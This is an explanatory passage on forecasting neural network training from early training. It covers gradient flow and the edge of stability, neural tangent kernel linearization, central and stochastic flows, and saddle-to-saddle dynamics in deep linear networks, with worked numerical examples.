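# Forecasting the training dynamics of neural networks from early training

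## What it means to forecast a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to slightly improve the network's answers on example data. A training run is one complete course of training, from the initial weights to the last update. Forecasting a run means estimating a later feature of it before the run reaches that point, such as its final error or when the network will gain an ability. Researchers have tried to do this using mathematical theory, experiments on copies of a run, and statistics from past runs.

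### The update rule

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of a deep learning system: an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The objective, or loss, is a single number L(θ) that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on the data. For language models it is usually the average surprise at the next piece of text, in units called nats. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill:

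θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts the updates and η is the learning rate, or step size.

In practice, each update uses only a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, so the computed gradient is a noisy estimate of the true one. A run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same settings but different seeds end with different weights but often almost the same loss. In a controlled set of language-model runs in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the final losses of runs that differed only in the seed had a standard deviation of 0.006 nats. A forecast of the final loss from the settings alone, without the seed, cannot be expected to have a typical error much smaller than that.

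The learning rate usually changes during a run according to a schedule. Marin, an open lab that trains language models in public, used a cyclic schedule for its model with 8 billion weights, in which the rate climbs during a warmup, stays at its peak for a long plateau and then decays, after which the plateau and decay repeat. The decays let the lab periodically measure how good the model was, because the loss at a high learning rate makes a model look worse than it is. A loss curve therefore reflects the schedule as well as the learning, and someone who extends the plateau without knowing that a decay is coming will miss the drop in loss. The start of the curve can also mislead, since it may be flat only because the warmup has barely begun.

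The prefix is the early part of a run that a forecaster is allowed to see. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the run, which a researcher can measure or use to restart training.

### Gradient flow and what it leaves out

Suppose the learning rate shrinks toward zero while the number of updates grows to compensate. The jumps then blend into continuous motion, known as gradient flow:

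dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Time t now stands for the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019) presents both equations and explains that theorists like the second because it may have a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the weights at any time from the initial weights without computing the steps in between.

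Theory can partly bound how far real training departs from gradient flow. For least-squares regression, *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) bounds the gap for small enough step sizes. The bound is proportional to the step size but grows exponentially with training time. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) links a larger gap to large step sizes and steep losses. It also traces much of the error to the early stage of training, which is a problem for forecasts that start from the initial weights.

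With larger steps, gradient descent can behave quite differently from gradient flow. For example, on the loss L(x) = ½Sx², with a single weight x and curvature S, gradient flow carries x smoothly to zero for any positive S, while gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − ηS) at every update. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, a curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so x switches sign at each update while shrinking toward zero. A curvature of 210 gives a factor of −1.1, so x still switches sign but moves farther from zero each time. Gradient descent diverges on this loss when S is above 2/η, which is 200 here.

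*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how neural networks routinely reach this threshold. The largest curvature of the loss, called the sharpness, tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η. The weights then start to oscillate and the loss rises for a while, but the oscillation pushes the sharpness back below 2/η. The oscillation dies down and the cycle starts again. This regime is called the edge of stability. In one of the paper's runs, which trained an image classifier with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold around update 2,900. These runs used the full dataset at every update, so minibatch noise did not contribute to the cycle.

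Gradient flow has no such oscillations and takes a different path through weight space. Cohen and colleagues derive a corrected equation, the central flow, which follows the average path through the oscillations and matches the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures. It does not yet cover minibatch noise. Plain gradient flow leaves out both the noise and the oscillations, so a learning rate schedule can only change how fast the weights move along a fixed path.

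### What to forecast, and from what

Saying that training is predictable means little without specifying what is being predicted. The final loss is one number, an average over many examples, and averages tend to behave regularly. A forecast of the whole loss curve must also get the timing and shape right. A forecast of the weights must get millions or billions of numbers right for one particular seed, and it is not obvious how to measure its error, because different weights can compute the same function. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning better than its current state?* (Hofmann and Mäder, 2026) uses this fact. For a common type of hidden unit, multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged but alters its response to further training.

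Besides the loss, a forecaster may want to predict when the network's behaviour will suddenly change, or what abilities or traits the finished model will have. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the observation that average loss falls smoothly while performance on single tasks may improve, level off or get worse. A forecaster could therefore predict the final loss correctly to three decimal places and still not know whether the model will be able to do arithmetic.

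The available information varies just as much. A forecaster may have the initial weights, the settings, the data, the prefix, records of earlier runs, or some combination of these. The settings can be read before any training, but a 20% prefix is available only after a fifth of the run.

In principle, a forecaster can learn nothing from the prefix that is not in its last checkpoint, provided the checkpoint includes the optimizer's internal state. That checkpoint, the remaining data and the remaining random choices together determine the rest of the run. History can help only a forecaster who reads the checkpoint imperfectly, but in practice every forecaster does. Hofmann and Mäder tested whether history helps, using small networks with 42 different training histories. At four checkpoints, they trained a copy of the network for 100 updates on a new task and recorded how quickly its loss fell.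 They then tried to predict that speed, once from measurements of the checkpoint alone and once with a compact summary of the history added. They had decided in advance to require an improvement of at least 10%. Adding the summary made the error 21.4% larger, with a 90% interval from 91.9% larger to 8.1% smaller. However, the test relied on only six histories, and they estimated that a reliable test for a 10% gain would need about 200 or more.

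### Why an open computation is hard to forecast

Simon and colleagues point out that the equations that govern training are known and that a researcher can record every weight, gradient and loss value, which is rarely true of complex systems in nature. Some labs also publish most of this information. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights that Marin trained entirely in the open, publishing its code, data, settings and metrics.

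The only sure way to learn how a training run will end is to carry it out, so a forecast is useful only if it takes less compute than the run. Marin's *About Delphi* reports a forecast of a run's final loss, registered in advance, that used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the result.

Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle to doing this for every target. An enormous number of weights interact nonlinearly, so knowing the rule for one update does not give a shortcut to predicting the result of a million updates.

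Sensitivity to small differences makes a training run harder to forecast. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) treats training as one map applied repeatedly, with noise from the choice of minibatches, random changes to the data and hardware irregularities. When all this noise is held fixed, the outcome depends only on the initial weights and is highly sensitive to them. The outcome can also be sensitive to the step size. In experiments with a small image classifier, *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) found one range of step sizes in which the size and sharpness of the final weights lay close to a smooth curve, and another in which they varied chaotically. Where training is chaotic, a tiny error in the starting conditions can make a forecast of the exact weights useless. A forecast of the loss may still be accurate, since many different sets of weights have nearly the same loss.

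### How to judge a forecast

Loss curves flatten, so a forecast can land close to the truth without any insight behind it. The usual check is the persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value. The skill score compares the two errors:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of the persistence forecast)

Suppose the last observed loss is 3.0, a forecaster predicts a final loss of 2.6, and the run ends at 2.5. The persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value, is off by 0.5, and the forecaster is off by 0.1. The ratio of the forecaster's error to the persistence error is 0.2, so the skill is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A perfect forecast scores 1 and the persistence forecast scores 0. A forecast of 3.2 would score −0.4 because its error is larger than the persistence forecast's.

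The measure comes from weather forecasting, and Zhao and colleagues use it for their benchmark of logged training runs. They average the error over several later points of each curve, then take the geometric mean of the error ratios across runs. In their worked example, a forecaster has an error of 0.05 on one run and 0.30 on another, while persistence has an error of 0.20 on both. The ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, and their geometric mean is 0.61, which gives a skill of 0.39. The total error falls by only 12.5%, however, so an average skill of 0.39 does not mean that the forecaster removes 39% of the error. The score is also undefined for a curve that stays flat after the forecast is made, because persistence then has zero error.

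Persistence gets harder to beat as a run goes on. In a second study, Hofmann and Mäder forecast the final test error of 1,560 small runs of up to 240 epochs (passes through the training data). After 12 epochs, using the current validation error as the forecast gave an average error of 0.680 on a logarithmic scale, while a compact model of the run's history gave 0.474, about 30% less. After 48 epochs, the errors were 0.319 and 0.316. Both forecasts had improved, but the history model had lost nearly all of its advantage. A skill score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the run the forecaster saw.

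A forecast must also be made before the outcome occurs. A researcher who fits a curve to a finished run chooses its shape and constants after seeing the outcome, so a close fit shows only that some smooth curve describes the run. On 129 runs, Zhao and colleagues found that the best smooth curve in hindsight reached a skill of 0.90, while the best real forecaster reached 0.76. Interpretations can also come from hindsight. Hofmann and Mäder concluded that history helps only while the current state is not yet informative about the target, but they say they formed this interpretation after seeing the results. It is a reasonable hypothesis to test on new runs.

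To be useful for forecasting, a quantity must be measurable early in training and add information to the simple measurements people already make. Correlation with the outcome doesn't establish either. Simon and colleagues mention statistics of trained weight matrices that correlate with a model's performance, but these describe the finished network and aren't available at the start. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026) tested whether measures of the geometric shape of the weights improve on ordinary diagnostics. In early classification of runs, the ordinary diagnostics reached 66.7% balanced accuracy, while the shape measures reached 60.0%, both alone and combined with the ordinary diagnostics. The difference came down to a single run, and each classifier had only 12 examples to learn from, so the result doesn't settle whether shape measures are useful. A new measurement's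 value for forecasting remains unclear until it is compared with existing ones.

### What forecasts are for

The simplest use of a forecast is to save compute. Developers try many settings, and each run they stop early frees machines for another. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) covers 23,788 runs across six combinations of architecture and dataset. Its predictors used the settings together with the loss, accuracy, gradients and weight sizes from the first few epochs, and they had most of their predictive power after a single epoch. The sample deliberately included many runs near the border between success and failure, so accuracy could differ in an ordinary search. The paper recommends using such forecasts to support a human operator, who still decides whether to stop a run.

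Forecasts could also help catch failing runs, though this is harder. Marin's 32-billion-weight run behaved as expected for about 70,000 updates, except that the loss had many more sudden spikes than the lab had seen in its smaller model. Some outside observers told the team that the run was doomed, and others said the spikes looked acceptable. Between roughly 70,000 and 80,000 updates, the training became unstable and the lab had to change the architecture. A dependable warning at update 30,000 would have been very valuable, but Zhao and colleagues found no method that reliably flags a failing run in advance.

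Developers also want to know what a model will be able to do before it exists, so they can prepare tests and safeguards or decide against the run. Simon and colleagues give safety as one of the main reasons to want a theory of training, because it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

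## Calculating training from the initial weights in linearized networks

The most ambitious kind of forecast is made before training starts. A researcher uses the initial weights, the data and the learning rate to calculate what the network will output after any number of updates. For most networks, the equations are too complicated to solve. They become solvable if the output changes in proportion to changes in the weights, and some real training comes close enough to this for the calculation to be useful.

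### The neural tangent kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on an input x, and θ₀ for the initial weights. A small change in the weights changes the output almost in proportion. The linearized network keeps only the proportional part:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how strongly the output on x responds to each weight at the start of training. These sensitivities stay fixed, so the output is linear in the weights, though it may still depend nonlinearly on the input.

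A training step on one example also shifts the outputs on others. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a table of these effects:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

An entry is large when the outputs on two inputs respond to the same weights in the same way.

Suppose the network trains on squared loss. Let rᵢ be the error on training example i, meaning the output minus the target, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. If t counts updates, gradient flow reads dθ/dt = −η∇L(θ). The gradient of the loss is the sum of the sensitivities ∇f(xⱼ; θ₀), each multiplied by its error rⱼ. Moving the weights against this gradient changes the errors at the rate

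drᵢ/dt = −η Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ

The weights have dropped out, leaving a linear equation for the errors alone. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training set that K only rescales, by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. If cₖ is the size of the error along eigenvector k, the solution is

cₖ(t) = cₖ(0) exp(−ηλₖt)

Each pattern shrinks at its own rate, whatever the others do. The loss is half the sum of the terms cₖ(0)² exp(−2ηλₖt).

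Suppose the training set is two similar photographs, and K is 5.5 for each photograph with itself and 4.5 between the two. The error pattern with equal errors on both photographs is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 5.5 + 4.5 = 10. The pattern with errors of equal size and opposite sign has eigenvalue 5.5 − 4.5 = 1. The network therefore corrects an error shared by both photographs ten times faster than it learns to tell them apart.

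An error falls to 1% of its initial size when ηλt reaches ln 100, or about 4.605. With a learning rate of 0.01, the times are very different for different eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue | Error left after 100 updates | Updates until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 46 |
| 1 | 37% | 461 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 4,605 |

Actual gradient descent multiplies the error in the top row by 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9 at every update. It needs 44 updates instead of the 46 predicted by gradient flow, so gradient flow is a good approximation here. The loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as patterns with small eigenvalues come to make up most of the remaining error. It can never level off and then drop sharply, so the theory doesn't describe runs where this happens.

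### Lazy and rich training

Under gradient flow, the formula is exact if the kernel never changes. Simon and colleagues describe a limit in which this happens, where the hidden layers become infinitely wide while the initial weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width. Each output then depends on so many weights that none has to change much. The network fits the data while its features, the internal quantities it computes from an input, stay the same. Theorists call this lazy training. They can also calculate the expected error on new data in this regime, given the structure of the inputs.

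Training at infinite width can be rich rather than lazy, meaning that the features adapt to the data. This happens if the last layer's weights shrink as 1/width instead, because the output then starts at zero and the other weights have to move further to compensate. The kernel changes with the features, so a forecaster would need its future values, which depend on the training run being forecast.

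The hidden weights of a network of ordinary width can move far from their initial values during training or stay close to them, depending on the output multiplier. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three hidden units. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grow and line up with the three target directions. With a multiplier of 30, they barely move, even though the loss falls.

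Practical networks learn features, and the lazy approximation often overestimates how much data they need. The rich limit has been more useful in practice. It led to a set of scaling rules, the maximal update parameterization (μP), under which the best learning rate stays nearly constant as a network gets wider. In one comparison of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the best learning rate fell with width under the standard rules but hardly moved under μP. A developer can therefore tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use it for a wide one, though μP does not predict the loss curve. Simon and colleagues add that the theory, which concerns infinite width, does not fully explain how well the rules work at practical widths.

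### Predicting training time before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a new task, suits the linear approximation because the weights tend to stay near their starting point. In *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020) tested the approximation on ResNet-18, an image classifier pre-trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They built small tasks from seven datasets, with five randomly chosen classes per task and up to 150 images per class, and varied the learning rate and batch size.

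Zancato and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The errors have no closed-form solution under this loss, so the team computed the kernel at the pre-trained weights and solved the equation for the outputs numerically, adding a random term for minibatch noise. ResNet-18 has millions of weights, but the equation has only one unknown for each output on each training image, or at most 3,750 here. Many optimizers also use momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. To account for a momentum of m, they replaced the learning rate η with η/(1 − m), so a momentum of 0.9 is treated as a tenfold higher learning rate.

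The calculation forecast the first update at which the smoothed loss would come within a chosen margin of its value after 150 updates. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within 13% of the true time for full-batch gradient descent and within 20% for minibatch training. Training took 30 to 45 times as much compute as the calculation.

Accuracy depended on the learning rate and the margin. With a margin of 1%, the errors on the seven datasets ranged from 5 to 10 updates at a low learning rate and from 6 to 21 at a rate 50 times higher. With a margin of 40%, which a run reaches early, no error exceeded 9 updates. Forecasts were worst for recognizing surface materials. Zancato and colleagues suggest that the features had to change more for this task because textures differ so much from the objects in ImageNet.

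The predicted times for minibatch training tended to be too short, and lines fitted to predicted against actual times had slopes between 0.78 and 0.91. The target was defined relative to the loss at update 150, so a forecast could get the timing right but the level of the loss wrong. The weights of the linearized and real networks sometimes moved far apart while their outputs stayed close, so the method could predict the loss without tracking the weights.

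### How soon the kernel settles

Training from random weights is a harder case. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how the kernel changes while ResNet-20, a small image classifier, learns to sort pictures into 10 or 100 classes. They compared the kernels K and K′ at two moments by treating each as one long list of numbers and computing

distance = 1 − (K · K′) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

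The distance is zero when one kernel is a rescaled copy of the other. Dividing its growth over 0.4 epochs by the elapsed time gives the kernel's speed. The kernel changed very rapidly for the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slower, roughly constant speed. A run with a constant learning rate showed the same pattern, so drops in the learning rate did not cause it. The slowdown came at about the time the run became committed to one loss basin, a region of weight space whose points can be joined by straight lines without the loss rising.

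To find out when the linear approximation starts to work, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to some epoch, then froze the kernel and trained only the linearized network. Linearizing at the random initial weights gave poor results. Linearizing after three or four epochs of normal training instead reduced the final error by at least two thirds. When they switched somewhere between epochs 30 and 90, the linearized network ended with about the same test error as a network trained normally for 200 epochs.

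Finite step size explained only part of the early gap between the full and linearized networks. In a control experiment, the full network was trained further at a very low learning rate instead of being linearized. It still outperformed the linearized network when the switch came in the first few epochs, but not when it came later. Early training therefore has nonlinear effects that persist even when the steps are very small.

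A forecaster using this kernel would thus need the first 15% to 45% of the run, and even that may not be enough. Fort and colleagues compared final error rates, and they stopped the linearized training when its test error was lowest. The two networks can reach the same error without one predicting the path of the other, and the frozen kernel did not describe training at high learning rates.

Both experiments used small image classifiers, and later evidence favours the approach of Zancato and colleagues. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that fine-tuning language models is also nearly linear. Using this to make a forecast could require a lot of computation, because the computation needed for the full kernel grows with the square of the number of outputs. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, often tens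 of thousands, compared with five in the image tasks. Researchers already use the kernel for a more modest purpose, to estimate which training examples influenced a model's behaviour.

### The averaged path at the edge of stability

The size of the training steps causes a second problem, which would remain even if a forecaster knew how the kernel would change. A linearized network with squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of a real network's loss usually rises during training until it reaches the edge of stability. From then on, even an exact solution of gradient flow follows a different path from the one the network takes.

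The central flow of Cohen and colleagues corrects the path by averaging over the oscillations. Let θ be the average position of the weights, and suppose that they swing away from it by a distance x along the direction u in which the loss curves most. With S for the sharpness, the gradient at the displaced position is approximately

∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ)

The middle term averages to zero because x keeps changing sign. The last term contains x², which is never negative, so it does not cancel. Its effect is to push the weights toward lower sharpness, and the push grows with the swings. The average position then follows

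dθ/dt = −η [∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)]

where σ² is the average of x². Computing every swing would be hard, but Cohen and colleagues found a way around it. They observed that the sharpness stays near 2/η, and only one value of σ² holds it there:

σ² = 2 ∇S · (−∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

When the sharpness is below the threshold, or when following the loss gradient would already lower it, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. If the weights oscillate in several directions at once, a matrix replaces σ².

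In a two-weight example from Berthier (2026), *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, the loss is L(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² − 0.01(x + y) and the learning rate is 0.3, so the threshold 2/η is about 6.67. While x is near 0, the sharpness is close to y, and the −0.01y term in the loss raises y by 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 per update. Starting from 5, y reaches the threshold after about 556 updates. It would keep rising under gradient flow, but gradient descent makes x oscillate, which pushes y back down. The two effects balance, and y stops rising on average, once the average of x² reaches 0.02.

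Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and the sequence model Mamba. The image models classified a subset of the CIFAR-10 pictures, and the sequence models learned to sort. In each test, gradient descent, the central flow and ordinary gradient flow started from the same weights. The central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent in weight space, much closer than gradient flow did. It also predicted the variance of the oscillations, even though the individual swings are often chaotic when several directions are at the threshold. Adding the total variance divided by η to the loss at the average position gives the smoothed loss.

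The agreement weakened at high learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with ReLU units, whose response has a kink. It was often closer for squared loss than for cross-entropy. For one image classifier at high learning rates, the central flow still matched the loss curve after its outputs on a test image had visibly begun to differ from the real network's.

A more basic drawback of forecasting with the central flow is that it has no general closed-form solution, so a researcher has to follow it step by step, repeatedly estimating the largest curvatures and how they change. This takes more computation than gradient descent itself, and Cohen and colleagues could run it only for small networks. They offer the flow as a way to understand training.

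### Cheaper equations, and equations with noise

*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) builds on this work with three equations for the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. When a network first reaches the threshold, its sharpness overshoots and then settles. Edge Flow reproduces this behaviour, which the central flow averages out. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) also builds on this work, treating the oscillating weights as the two ends of a moving rod. It followed gradient descent closely on a test loss with two weights, but Marion argues that it misses the initial stabilization at the threshold. Simulating Edge Flow takes about three times as much compute as gradient descent, so it saves no compute, but it may help researchers understand loss spikes and try out remedies.

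Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally. Berthier argues, also without a rigorous proof, that it becomes the exact limit of gradient descent when the loss is shaped like a steep valley whose floor slopes gently, with a slope proportional to a small number ε. Each swing across the valley then takes about one update, the rise and fall of the sharpness takes on the order of 1/√ε updates, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, these are 1, 10 and 100 updates. Averaging over the faster timescales makes sense when they are this far apart. The argument assumes that the limiting path never exceeds the sharpness threshold. For some artificial losses, this assumption fails and the central flow does too.

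None of these models includes minibatch noise, which nearly all practical training has. *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) adds it by calculating the average and spread of the weights over many runs that start from the same point but draw different minibatches. This suits a forecaster who knows the settings but not the order of the data. The spread pushes the average away from sharply curved regions. According to the paper's equations, variation in curvature between batches makes the weights unstable at a sharpness somewhat below 2/η.

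Schmid and Murray first compared the equations with 800 runs of a linear network with eight weights. With large steps and small batches, the equations matched the average loss curve much better than gradient flow did. They then took a small classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, started 256 copies from a point partway through training and trained each for 200 updates. The equations predicted the average weights to within the sampling error of 256 runs. At low and moderate noise, they also predicted the total variance to within 10%. With smaller batches, and therefore more noise, a few runs strayed far from the rest and the variance predictions became inaccurate, because Schmid and Murray assume that the weights follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

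### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues, who include Cohen, argue that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with the branch of physics that calculates how forces move objects. The theory would start from the update rule and predict broad statistics of training rather than the movement of each weight. Their evidence includes solvable cases such as linearized networks, limits such as infinite width, and rules for choosing hyperparameters, such as μP. It also includes similarities between networks with different architectures and training data, and simple empirical laws, such as the power laws that relate a model's final loss to its size, data and compute.

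No theory can yet reliably calculate the exponents of those power laws from the data and architecture, or explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks. Forecasters still have to predict the final loss of a large language model by extrapolating from measurements of smaller or earlier runs.

Simon and colleagues answer several objections, including that capable people have looked for such a theory for decades without finding it. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments now give theorists quick feedback, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. These points show that past failure is weak evidence against the programme, but not that the programme will succeed.

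Critics also say that the networks theorists can solve are primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues accept that a complete theory of language models would take a long time, but they point out that theories of small parts are already useful. μP is a good example, since developers can check for themselves whether a learning rate transfers.

A harder objection for forecasting is that people care about what a model does, and equations for weights and losses are too fine-grained to show it. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. Between the two they place interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, which they compare to biology. This is a sensible division of labour, but it does not yet provide a way to calculate an ability from a loss curve.

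Simon and colleagues say the field needs both this theory and a theory of data, because what a network learns depends on the structure of its data. Some people think it needs only the theory of data. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues guessed that people working with AI were more likely to make the breakthroughs than AI alone, although others expect AI to work out the theory before people do. They also argue that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves, an argument that holds whoever finds the theory.

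The first open problem on their list is to find a general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs. Linearized networks are linear in their weights. Deep linear networks, the other standard solvable model, are nonlinear in their weights but linear in their inputs. Their loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, which cannot happen with a fixed kernel.

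## Calculating the stages of learning in deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear step in between:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

Here L is the number of matrices, at least two. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the extra layers change how the network learns. The gradient for each matrix depends on the current values of the others, which makes the equations for the weights nonlinear and lets the hidden features change during training. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives conditions under which these equations still have an exact solution.

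### The growth of one mode

Saxe and colleagues began with a linear network with two weight matrices, trained by gradient flow on squared error. They assumed whitened inputs, whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and target outputs. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode links an input pattern to an output pattern, and its singular value s is the strength of the link.

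Suppose a task has two inputs and two outputs. The correlation is 2.5 between each input and its own output, and 1.5 between each input and the other output. Raising both inputs raises both outputs, with strength 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. Raising one input and lowering the other moves the outputs in opposite directions, with strength 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. The task therefore has two modes, with s = 4 and s = 1.

The other assumption is that the initial weights are small and already aligned with the task, so that each mode passes through the hidden layer along its own direction and never interferes with the rest. Let p be the weight that carries a mode into the hidden layer and q the weight that carries it out. Gradient flow gives

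τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)  and  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where t counts updates and τ is one divided by the learning rate. The network's strength on this mode is a = pq. If p and q start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is very slow while a is near zero, speeds up as a increases and stops when a reaches s. From an initial strength a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

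a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Setting a = s/2 gives the time at which the mode reaches half strength:

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

With a₀ = 0.001, this is about 1.04τ for the mode with s = 4 and 3.45τ for the mode with s = 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, τ is 100 updates, so the two modes reach half strength around updates 104 and 345. The loss is half the sum of (s − a)² over the modes:

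| Time | Strength of the s = 4 mode | Strength of the s = 1 mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5τ | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5τ | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The loss barely moves at first, plunges around 1τ, nearly levels off between 1.5τ and 2τ, and then falls again.

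### How much the initial weights matter

The learning time depends only logarithmically on the initial strength a₀. Making a₀ ten times smaller delays the s = 1 mode by about 1.15τ and the s = 4 mode by about 0.29τ. The order is even less sensitive to initial strength. The weaker mode would have to start at about 0.11, over a hundred times the initial strength of the other, to reach half strength first. A forecaster who knows the correlations in the data and the rough size of the initial weights can therefore predict both order and timing without knowing the random seed.

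Initial weights are normally random rather than aligned, so Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on a linear network with small random initial weights. They trained it to associate 32 items with 1,000 features each, and generated the features from a branching tree so that related items had similar ones. The measured strengths followed the predicted curves reasonably well, with some delay because the modes competed. A network with tanh units, whose response flattens for large signals, behaved similarly, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depended on the task.

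The timing becomes much more sensitive to the initial weights when the network has more layers. For L matrices that start with equal strength on a mode, Saxe and colleagues derived

τ da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) (s − a)

With three matrices and s = 1, a mode that starts at 0.001 takes about 9.1τ to reach half strength, and one that starts at 0.0001 takes about 20.7τ. Reducing the starting value tenfold therefore more than doubles the time, compared with an increase of a third for two matrices.

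### From saddle to saddle

The plateaus occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Setting all the weights to zero gives one such point, because each layer's gradient contains the other layers' weights as a factor. A network with small initial weights starts close to it. After learning the strongest mode, the network approaches another saddle, where the remaining modes are still near zero. It leaves when the next mode has grown large enough.

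Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured that deep linear networks with very small initial weights go through a sequence of saddles in this way. They proved a result for the path between the first two saddles and supported the rest with experiments. With larger initial weights, a wide network starts close to a solution and far from any saddle. This is called the lazy regime. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculated all the saddles and jump times for a simpler model, in which each coefficient of a linear function is the product of two weights.

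*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to nonlinear networks. It shows that the solutions of a narrow network reappear as stationary points, usually saddles, in a wider one. A wide network on a plateau can therefore behave like a narrow one, and it gains one or a few effective units with each drop in the loss. A unit may be a hidden neuron, an image filter or an attention head (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions).

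Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why one component gets ahead of the others. In linear networks, stronger modes in the data grow faster. In networks whose units respond quadratically to their weights, the lead comes from chance differences in the initial weights. For example, if two units follow dv/dt = v² and start at 0.011 and 0.010, the first reaches 1 at about t = 90, when the second is still at 0.10, so a 10% difference has grown to a tenfold one. Forecasting such a network therefore requires the initial weights themselves, not just their typical size.

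This distinction leads to three predictions, all of which held in simulations by Zhang and colleagues. Adding hidden units to a linear network should make little difference to its loss curve. Adding heads to linear self-attention, a simplified transformer layer of the quadratic type, should shorten the plateaus, because the largest initial values then lie closer together. Making all the modes equally strong should remove every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shorten them in the attention model. The simulations also showed that larger random initial weights shorten the plateaus.

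Tanh networks are a likely exception. They begin like linear networks, but their early weights do not lead them toward the corresponding saddle. The analysis of training also covers only two-layer networks and rests partly on informal arguments. For deep networks with ReLU units, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that, in the deeper layers, a single mode dominates the best direction of escape from the first saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

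### Alternating gradient flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned the saddle-to-saddle picture into a forecasting algorithm for two-layer networks. It divides the hidden neurons into active ones, which shape the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still near zero. A dormant neuron's utility is

U = average over the data of (neuron's output) × (remaining error)

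where the remaining error is the target minus the output of the active neurons. Each dormant neuron turns toward directions of higher utility while growing slowly. It becomes active when its accumulated utility reaches a threshold:

∫ κU dt = c/η

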